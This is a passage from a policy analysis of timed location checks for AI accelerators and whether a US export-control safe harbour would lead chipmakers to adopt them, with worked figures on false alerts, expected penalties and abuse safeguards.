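Even the higher figure is small for a large chipmaker. If the network covered a million chips, $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip, or 0.05% of the price of a $25,000 accelerator. Paying people to investigate failed checks could cost much more, depending on how often lawful chips fail them.

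### False alarms in a large fleet

If a chipmaker checks 100,000 chips once a month and the check wrongly flags 1% of lawful chips, it will produce 1,000 false alerts a month even when no chips have been diverted. At three hours per alert, the firm would need about 19 full-time investigators. A fleet of a million chips would need about 190, whose wages would probably exceed the cost of the servers.

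The proportion of alerts that are real depends heavily on how much diversion there is. This table assumes that the check flags 90% of diverted chips as well as 1% of lawful ones:

| Diverted chips among 100,000 | Lawful chips flagged | Diverted chips flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 500 | 995 | 450 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 950 | 4,500 | 83% |

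If 50 chips are missing, an investigator who picks an alert at random will find a lawful chip about 24 times out of 25. An alert is stronger evidence of diversion if it comes from a customer who already looks suspicious, or if hundreds of chips at one site fail together while other chips in the region reply normally.

Repeating the check would help if the errors were independent. A lawful chip with a 1% chance of failing one check would have a 0.01% chance of failing two, so the 1,000 false alerts would fall to 10. But many errors are not independent. A broken cable could disconnect every chip in a data centre for days, and a change in internet routing could slow all their replies. A second check would then fail for the same reason as the first, although an investigator could resolve hundreds of these alerts with one phone call.

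The 1% rate is an assumption, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a real one for Fleet Intelligence. IAPS's experiments show how much the rate depends on the regulator's rules. A cautious regulator might calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because no signal can travel faster. A 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km rather than 1,000 km, and chips near a restricted country would have to reply faster to pass. IAPS found that lawful chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time, which could mean over 50,000 false alerts in a fleet of 100,000.

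Internet routes can also make distance a poor guide to delay. IAPS found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At 200 km per millisecond, a 356-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 35,600 km of the server. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the result would not rule out any location. The obvious remedy is to use servers with good connections close to the data centres. IAPS suggests that a few would be enough for each region far from a restricted country, while parts of East Asia might need one for each major city.

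### Missing replies and tampering

The check misses chips that are switched off or offline. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it also cannot track chips in transit, whether in a lorry or a warehouse, because it works only once someone has installed them and connected them to a network.

A diverted chip may never reply to a location check, in which case the chipmaker would not see it in the wrong country. To detect this, the chipmaker would need a list of every chip sold and a deadline for each one's first reply, perhaps 60 days after delivery. Without a deadline, a smuggler could claim for years that the servers were still in their boxes.

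Someone could try to defeat the check by interfering with the timing, the trusted servers or the chip's key. Slowing the replies enlarges the area where the chip could be, so the chip would fail under a rule that requires fast replies. Interfering with the key is more serious because if another device could sign with the same key, the server would measure the distance to that device instead.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to identify chips without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and these affect the order in which parts of a chip finish competing tasks. Tee and Happel recorded this pattern as a "fingerprint" on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with ten runs for each of two settings, then tried to match later runs to the right chip. A single run succeeded 98.8% of the time, and taking the better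 of two runs succeeded every time.

The perfect score is promising, but the sample is small. Its 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Matching would also become harder with thousands of similar chips to choose from, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as temperatures change and chips age.

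Speed is a bigger problem, because each fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to produce, while a useful location check has to detect differences of a few milliseconds. A 0.34% variation in run time would be as long as the 10-millisecond round trip itself. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful as an occasional test of identity than as part of the distance measurement.

Avellar and Grunewald rate timed checks as highly effective, meaning difficult to evade even for well-funded, state-linked buyers. They say the rating reflects their judgement rather than tests. The 2024 IAPS paper was more cautious. It predicted that sophisticated opponents could get around the check, but that it would deter companies afraid of being caught and raise costs for the rest. The cautious view fits the evidence better, since no large public trial has tested a working system against skilled attackers.

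### Why the right location does not prove a lawful sale

Export law covers who receives a chip and what they do with it, as well as where it goes. Suppose the Malaysian data centre with 10,000 accelerators passes every check for a year. Its owner then sells the building and everything in it to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips stay in place and still reply from Malaysia, but the transfer needs a licence because the new owner's parent is in China. If the sale goes ahead without one, the location check will never reveal the violation.

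| Question | What a passed check shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in China? | Strong evidence that it was not there when it replied | An inspection, if the reply is too slow |
| Is it in the approved building? | Usually only that it is in the region | An inspection of the running chip |
| Who owns the chip? | Nothing | Sales contracts and company registers |
| Who is using it remotely? | Nothing | The cloud provider's customer and billing records |
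| Was the sale licensed? | Nothing | The licence and shipping documents |

Remote use of chips has mattered more legally since BIS issued its November 2026 rule. A cloud company in Singapore could break the rule by renting chips to a customer the rule prohibits, even if every chip passed its location check. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply the rule to its servers worldwide.

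Cloud records could fill part of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors calculate how much computing each customer has used by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, would perform about 10^24 operations. The total could reveal that a customer is training a much larger model than its stated business would need. But auditors would need access to billing and usage records, which customers may consider far more sensitive than a chip's rough location.

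The location check's narrow scope also benefits honest customers. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the check would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip. A check that could show how a chip was used would leave customers with less privacy.

Licensed sales cause a different problem, because a chip in China may be there legally. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China. An H200 that replied from Shanghai could therefore be complying with its licence, so an alert system has to compare each reply with the chip's own licence rather than with a list of banned countries. If the licensed buyer works for the Chinese military, confirming the chip's location does not remove the risk, and the remedy is to change the licensing decision.

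### How much proof legal protection should require

A location check can still be valuable evidence for a firm or its customer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a cheap way for chip owners to show that they still have their chips. BIS should demand more proof when it offers more protection in return.

For a modest penalty reduction, BIS could reasonably accept a check that independent testers had found reliable on ordinary networks. Full immunity would require convincing evidence that the check can withstand well-funded people who have the chip in their possession and months to work on it. The published tests do not come close to that. A rebuttable presumption of due diligence falls between the two, and could fairly require the following:

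- A trusted server times a signed reply from the chip. Coordinates supplied by the customer do not count.
- Independent testers have measured how often the check flags lawful chips and how often it misses diverted ones.
- Each chip replies by a deadline after delivery and at regular intervals afterwards.
- The firm compares the replies with a complete list of the chips it sold, and treats a missing reply as unexplained rather than as a pass.
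- Investigators follow up unexplained failures with a different kind of check.

Inspections are the most obvious follow-up, but they need the same care. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm in advance whom they will meet and check that the servers run. An inspector could also have a running chip return a signed reply on the spot, which would be much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker.

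Another proposal is to ask owners to ship a specific, randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chip were in China. This would interrupt some work, but data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

Firms would have to keep the results long enough to use them. Fleet Intelligence stores data for 365 days by default, although customers can change this. The government generally has five years to bring a civil case, so a chipmaker accused in 2030 of ignoring a diversion in 2027 might no longer have its best evidence. BIS could require a third party to keep the records for at least five years, which would also stop customers from deleting them.

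The protection should cover only what the check tests. A year of fast, signed replies from Malaysia would be good evidence against a charge that the chipmaker ignored signs that its chips were in China, but would not rebut a charge that it ignored signs of a Chinese company taking over the data centre.

### Chipmaking tools and design software

The same features would do little for firms such as Applied Materials, which usually know where their machines are. An equipment maker could add a signing key and a network connection, but factories often keep their machines off the public internet to protect trade secrets. The legal questions are more often about who owns the factory, which chips it makes and whether the equipment maker may supply parts.

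A location check could be more useful for second-hand tools, which some manufacturers lose track of after several resales. But a machine may sit switched off in a warehouse for months, so an occasional visit by an engineer might provide better evidence than a timed signal. There are also far fewer of these machines than AI chips, which makes visits more practical.

Design software has no fixed location to verify. A customer can copy it to another computer, or run it on a server in California while an engineer operates it from Shanghai. Timing the server's replies would locate the server but not the engineer. Many programs will not run without a licence key issued by the software firm, which gives the firm a more direct control. Checking who receives that key and who logs in with it would address the legal question better than checking the computer's location.

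## Whether a safe harbour would change a firm's decision

A safe harbour could reduce the legal risk that alerts create for a chipmaker. Whether it would persuade a firm to install location checks depends on how likely BIS is to penalise the firm, what the checks cost, and how much the firm earns from chips that end up in China.

### What an alert does to the firm that receives it

Suppose again that 500 of the 10,000 accelerators in the Malaysian data centre stop replying, and the alert appears on an engineer's screen. It is unclear whether the company now knows anything. Export Law Blog, discussing a BIS case against Amplifier Research, pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the list of violations covers when a company knows something, or whether it knows everything each employee knows. In the Cadence case, BIS treated the sales staff's knowledge as the company's, so a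 cautious lawyer would assume the engineer's counts too.

A chipmaker that leaves an alert unread may still be charged with acting with knowledge. BIS brought that charge against Unisol, the thermal-camera seller, after an outsider had warned it, and GW Thompson Law notes that the charging letter did not address whether anyone had read the warning. A chipmaker would have less of an excuse than Unisol, because it would have designed the alerts and chosen who received them.

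A failed check alone is weak evidence of diversion. But if the firm calls the data centre, gets evasive answers and concludes that the chips have almost certainly gone to China, BIS's *Part 764* bans it from selling or servicing those chips, or negotiating to do so.

The ban covers the missing chips rather than the customer, so the firm could keep supporting the 9,500 chips that still respond. A new order would be harder to justify, because the ban also covers goods that someone is about to export unlawfully, and a firm that believed a customer had just diverted 500 chips would struggle to explain why it trusted that customer with more. Most firms would stop selling to that customer. If the customer had been about to buy another 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, the alert would cost the chipmaker a $250 million sale, and none of the four forms of safe harbour would restore it.

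The alert also gives investigators a date for the firm's suspicion, which they can compare with the date of the next shipment. If the firm shipped more chips a month later, it would be easier for BIS to call the case egregious and for prosecutors to prove wilfulness.

The firm can ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with the goods. But it has to describe the violation, the goods and the parties, and it can't send the chips even a firmware update until BIS answers.

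BIS has given this kind of advance permission before. After the United States ended its broad embargo on Libya in 2004, BIS let firms service less sensitive goods that others might have sent there illegally. Firms had 90 days to report everything they knew about how the goods had arrived, and anyone who had taken part in the illegal export could not use the rule. A chip version would have to be narrower, because Washington is still trying to keep the best accelerators out of China, whereas it had stopped trying to keep most civilian goods out of Libya. It could let a firm locate the chips and repair the verification check, but not improve the chips' performance.

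### Whether it is safer not to look

The simplest way to avoid alerts is not to install the checks. Wilful avoidance of facts can count as knowledge under BIS's *Part 772*, but a firm usually needs some hint that a fact exists before it can wilfully avoid it. A chipmaker with no checks is therefore probably safe if nothing about the customer looks suspicious, but less safe if it already suspects the customer and turns down a cheap way to find out.

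The "reasonable person" standard that BIS proposed in 2004 would have made ignorance riskier. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that firms would feel strong pressure to investigate public information about their transactions, and said the existing definition "has not posed a major challenge" for its members. Its letter, in BIS's *Record of Comments*, is good evidence that the present test does not push chip firms to search very hard.

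The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribing foreign officials, has used the same "high probability" test since 1988. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the test drives both compliance and enforcement over bribes paid through third-party agents. BIS adopted the wording in 1996, but it has had less effect on chip sales.

Enforcement probably explains the difference. US authorities have repeatedly fined companies over bribes paid by their agents. By contrast, Grunewald and Fist (2025) say in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that export control law encourages firms to do only the minimum due diligence needed to avoid legal exposure. They add that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without proof of positive knowledge. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies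 with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags properly and a violation follows.

The law professor Jennifer Arlen described the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a firm is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tries to prevent them, spending on detection also raises the chance that the government will discover the crimes and punish the firm. The firm may then spend less on detection.

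### The expected penalty

A firm can put a rough price on its diversion risk by multiplying four numbers:

Expected penalty = sales × share diverted × chance of a penalty × penalty multiple

The multiple is the penalty divided by the value of the diverted goods. Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of accelerators a year and customers divert 3% of them, worth $300 million. The legal maximum is generally twice that value, or $600 million. The expected penalty is $6 million a year if the chance of paying the maximum is 1%, and $120 million if it is 20%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has good data on the share diverted or the chance of paying.

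The expected penalty depends as much on the multiple as on the chance of being penalised. If the penalty were 27% of the value of the sales, as Seagate's was, even a 20% chance of paying it would produce an expected penalty of only $16 million. Delay also lowers the figure. If the penalty arrives four years later and the firm discounts future costs by 10% a year, $120 million is worth about $82 million today. The formula leaves out denial orders, which would raise the expected cost. If the firm made $5 billion a year in profit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a year's profit would add $5 million.

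A firm with $10 billion in annual sales would sell 400,000 chips at $25,000 each. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If 1% of lawful chips failed each monthly check and each alert took three hours to resolve, the firm would also need about 76 investigators, who might cost $11 million a year. A reasonable working total is $20 million a year, or 0.2% of sales.

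If the checks stopped half the diversion, they would halve the expected penalty. That would save the firm $3 million if the chance of a penalty were 1%, and $60 million if it were 20%. The checks would save more than they cost once the chance passed about 7%.

That result assumes the firm loses nothing by stopping a diversion, which is true only if lawful buyers take the same chips. If half the price is profit, the $150 million of sales that the checks prevent would have earned the firm $75 million. The firm still earns that profit during a shortage, because another customer buys the chips, but it may lose most of it during a glut.

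| Stopped sales that lawful buyers replace | Profit lost | Chance of a penalty at which the checks pay |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | 7% |
| 80% | $15 million | 12% |
| Half | $37.5 million | 19% |
| None | $75 million | 32% |

A firm with plenty of unsold chips would therefore have a financial reason not to check whether its chips were being diverted, even if a quarter of diversions led to the maximum penalty. Few executives would think about it in purely financial terms, and some would install verification features because they did not want to arm China's military. But a policy should still work on firms that decide on financial grounds alone.

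### What protection is worth

So far, the chance that a chipmaker will pay for a customer's diversion has been close to zero. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion, and penalties of twice that value would total $7 billion. Grunewald and Fist argue that several documented cases from that year could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. In one, a smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. BIS does not appear to have collected any such penalty from a chipmaker.

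When liability is this rare, protection from it is worth little. In the example, full immunity from a 1% risk saves the firm $6 million a year, less than a third of what the checks cost, and a 25% penalty reduction saves it only $1.5 million.

Those figures understate the value of protection in one respect, because the checks themselves make a penalty more likely. Suppose evidence from the alerts raises the chance of a penalty from 1% to 5% where enforcement is weak, and from 20% to 40% where it is strong. A rule that a properly handled alert is not evidence of knowledge would bring the chance back down. The table adds the $20 million cost of the checks to the expected penalty, and assumes that lawful buyers take the chips that would have gone to China.

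| Enforcement | No checks | Checks without protection | Checks with alerts protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $6 million | $35 million | $23 million |
| Strong | $120 million | $140 million | $80 million |

Under strong enforcement, a safe harbour would change the firm's decision. Installing the checks would leave the firm $20 million worse off without a safe harbour but $40 million better off with one. Under weak enforcement, a safe harbour would remove a $12 million deterrent, but the firm would still do better without the checks, because even with full immunity it would be paying $20 million to avoid a $6 million risk.

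The strong-enforcement result depends on how much evidence the alerts create. If the alerts left the chance of a penalty at 20%, the firm would install the checks even without protection. The chance could stay at 20% if most alerts had innocent explanations, or if investigators could already get equally good evidence from the firm's emails.

Firms may have other reasons to install verification features. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments confident in their monitoring might restrict fewer countries, which would give chipmakers more customers. They add that chipmakers could use the features to enforce their own terms of service, for instance against customers who buy cheap gaming chips and connect them to train AI models.

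Market access is the stronger of these incentives, and BIS has already experimented with it. According to rebuilding.tech, BIS made one type of advance approval for foreign data centres depend on whether the applicant could verify that chips had not left the intended country, and named timed location checks as a possible method. That approval was part of the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule. At a 50% profit margin, $40 million of extra sales, or 1,600 chips, would cover the cost of the checks in the example. A chipmaker could probably justify the checks to its board more easily with extra sales than with a discount on a penalty it does not expect to pay.

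### The safe harbour that BIS offered in 2004

Exporters have turned down a safe harbour before. BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) offered protection to any exporter that screened the parties to a sale, resolved every red flag and, before shipping, reported to BIS how it had done so. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It hoped the offer would encourage more exporters to follow its guidance and so prevent diversion.

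The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members made up more than 85% of the US chip industry, did not expect its members to use the scheme. In its letter to BIS, it called the scheme "far too complicated and risky" compared with simply applying for a licence. An exporter would have had to do much of the work of a licence application and then wait, and BIS would have returned any licence application for the same sale during the wait.

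The protection also did not cover the danger that worried firms most, which was liability when a firm was itself aware that a violation was more likely than not. It covered cases where BIS attributed knowledge to a firm because a reasonable person would have known.

BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006. It had received 18 comments, several of which predicted that few firms, if any, would use the safe harbour (Federal Register, 2006).

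This is the most direct evidence on how chip companies respond to such an offer, but the offer was tied to a tougher definition of knowledge, which the industry strongly opposed. The association said it would support a workable safe harbour under the existing definition, but it had in mind widely available goods of no strategic importance, a description that does not fit AI accelerators. A new scheme could avoid most of the delay if BIS approved each chip's verification feature once rather than reviewing every sale. It would also have to cover alerts, since they are the new risk a firm takes on.

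### Self-reporting in other fields

Environmental law provides better evidence because firms have used the protection. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived or reduced the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. If chipmakers behave the same way, BIS would need both to offer protection and to enforce the law harder.

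*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) is less encouraging. It found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and more often concerned paperwork. A chip safe harbour could have the same weakness. BIS might receive thousands of reports about broken network cables and very few about stolen servers, so it should not measure success by the number of reports.

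The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in a 1994 model that a firm will report its own violation if the reduced penalty is slightly less than the penalty it expects from staying silent. If BIS halves the penalty, a firm that cares only about money will report only when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 50%.

Settlements have sometimes been far more generous. GlobalFoundries disclosed its violations and paid 3% of the goods' value, against a maximum of 200%. A firm sure of the same treatment would report if its chance of being caught were above 1.5%. But Exyte also disclosed and paid 53%, which would make reporting worthwhile only if that chance were above about 27%. This difference is a good argument for a fixed reduction, because a reward can only affect a firm's decision if the firm can predict it.

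Compulsory reporting can undermine the reward for voluntary disclosure, as it can under BIS's rules against foreign boycotts. American firms must report certain boycott requests to the agency. If such a report reveals that the firm itself broke the rules, BIS treats it as information from another source. The firm can then lose credit for voluntary disclosure if an investigation begins before it makes a separate disclosure. BIS should not copy that rule for failed location checks.

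Rewards for informants aim instead to raise the chance of being caught. Grunewald and Fist credit the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme with helping to collect $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Such a wide range suggests that it is hard to tell which cases depended on a tip. But in the worked example, raising the chance of being caught from 1% to 20% does far more to justify the checks than any form of immunity.

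### Four cases under the four forms

The four forms of safe harbour can give very different results on the same facts. The table shows the results if each firm had met the scheme's technical conditions and the fixed reduction were 25%. In the fourth case, which is hypothetical, a chip designer sells 2,000 accelerators, worth $50 million in total, to a reseller that signs a false certificate and sends them to China.

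| Case | Full immunity | Affirmative defence | Presumption of due diligence | Fixed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Only if badly drafted | No | No | $63 million, if badly drafted |
| GlobalFoundries | Only if badly drafted | No | No | $125,000, if badly drafted |
| TSMC | Only if the scheme accepts design checks | Possibly | Possibly | $250 million on a $1 billion penalty, if it qualified |
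| Designer with a lying reseller | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless BIS has other evidence | A smaller fine, if BIS proves a violation |

A safe harbour should not help Applied Materials, because it knew that SMIC was the buyer. An affirmative defence would fail because nobody had misled the company about the customer, and a presumption of due diligence would not change its strict liability for its own shipments. A loosely worded fixed reduction, however, would have saved Applied Materials $63 million for installing a feature that had no bearing on its offence, even though a fixed reduction looks the most modest of the four options.

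A safe harbour should not protect GlobalFoundries, even though its violation was an honest mistake. BIS already treated the company leniently, and immunity for database errors would give other firms less reason to keep their customer records accurate.

TSMC's position is harder to judge. It makes chips to other companies' designs, so it could not have added a location check to Sophgo's chip and would not qualify under a scheme based only on location. A foundry's best defence against front companies is to examine the design and the customer.

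If TSMC did both properly and Sophgo deceived it, a presumption of due diligence would be fair. Full immunity would be too generous to a foundry that had the customer's design files.

A safe harbour best suits the designer whose reseller lied. When the chips miss the deadline for their first reply, the designer stops supplying the reseller and reports the missing chips to BIS. Under present law the designer would probably owe nothing, but it would have to worry about how BIS interpreted its alerts. Immunity, the defence and the presumption would each remove most of that worry. A fixed reduction is a poor fit, because an innocent firm should not have to pay even a reduced fine.

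This case also shows that a safe harbour should not exclude every unlicensed export by the firm itself. If the reseller had already arranged to send the chips to China, the designer's own sale could count as an unlicensed export, and the firm that most deserves protection would then be denied it. A better test is whether someone deceived the firm about the buyer, the destination or the use of the goods. The designer would pass, TSMC might, and Applied Materials and GlobalFoundries would fail.

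The designer should lose its protection if one of its salespeople had seen an email naming a buyer in Shenzhen before the chips left. Immunity without an exception for knowledge would wrongly still protect the firm. The defence would fail, and BIS could use the email to rebut the presumption.

### Conditions against abuse

A firm that wants only the legal protection has a reason to choose a weak check if weak and strong checks earn the same immunity. In the earlier example, a check that stops half the diversion could cost the firm up to $75 million in profit, while a check that catches nobody would not reduce its sales.

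BIS should grant a chipmaker safe harbour only after independent testers, whom the firm did not choose, have tried to defeat the verification feature with the chip in their possession. The testers should also check how the firm's staff respond, for example by arranging for a cooperative data centre to disconnect some chips without warning the firm and timing how long it takes to ask about them. If someone later defeats the feature, the firm should have a fixed period to repair it before new sales lose protection.

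Protection could also make a firm less careful about its customers, since it would have less to lose if one diverted chips. To qualify, a firm should have to keep screening customers and keep records showing that it checked who owned each one and whether the data centre could run the servers. BIS could also leave the firm to pay part of the penalty, like an insurance deductible. If BIS proved a violation, a qualifying firm might still pay 10% of the value of the diverted chips. For $300 million of chips, it would pay $30 million, which is enough to make screening worthwhile without threatening the firm.

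The scheme would do more harm than good if a firm could ignore its alerts and remain protected. It therefore needs a reporting deadline. As precedents, the EPA generally allows 21 days from discovery, while the Libya rule allowed 90. The shorter period suits chips better, because a smuggler can have them running within weeks. An outside operator should hold a copy of every alert so that the firm cannot deny having received one.

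A firm that misses the deadline should lose protection for later sales to that customer, but keep it for earlier ones. If the firm lost all its protection over a single late report, a manager who found an old alert in a colleague's inbox would have a strong reason not to report it.

Knowing conduct should end the protection, but BIS would have to decide whose knowledge counts. If only the compliance team's knowledge counted, sales staff would have a reason to hide information from that team, as Cadence's sales staff did in China. If any employee's knowledge counted, one dishonest salesperson could end the protection for an otherwise careful company. A reasonable compromise would count every employee's knowledge unless the employee had concealed it from the firm and the firm reported the matter as soon as it found out.

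Large firms could afford verification more easily. A server network costing $12.5 million a year would cost a firm selling 400,000 chips about $31 per chip. A start-up selling 10,000 chips would pay $1,250 per chip, or 5% of a $25,000 price. A shared network, open to every chipmaker at the same price per chip, would remove most of that gap. BIS could also let small sellers qualify through random audits instead of a server network.

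Slow decisions would hurt small firms too. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy warned BIS in its comments on the 2004 proposal that exporters could lose sales while they waited for an answer. It asked BIS to consider a 30-day limit, which it understood the American Bar Association might recommend. BIS had calculated that up to 106 of the 149 firms most likely to be affected might be small. A chip scheme should set a deadline for approving a feature, even if testing a new design takes longer than 30 days.

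The technical standard could favour large firms as well. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is already in use, so BIS might base the standard on it. Competitors would then have to imitate Nvidia's design or license it. BIS could avoid this by specifying how many diverted chips a check must catch and how many false alerts it may produce, and accepting any design that meets those figures.
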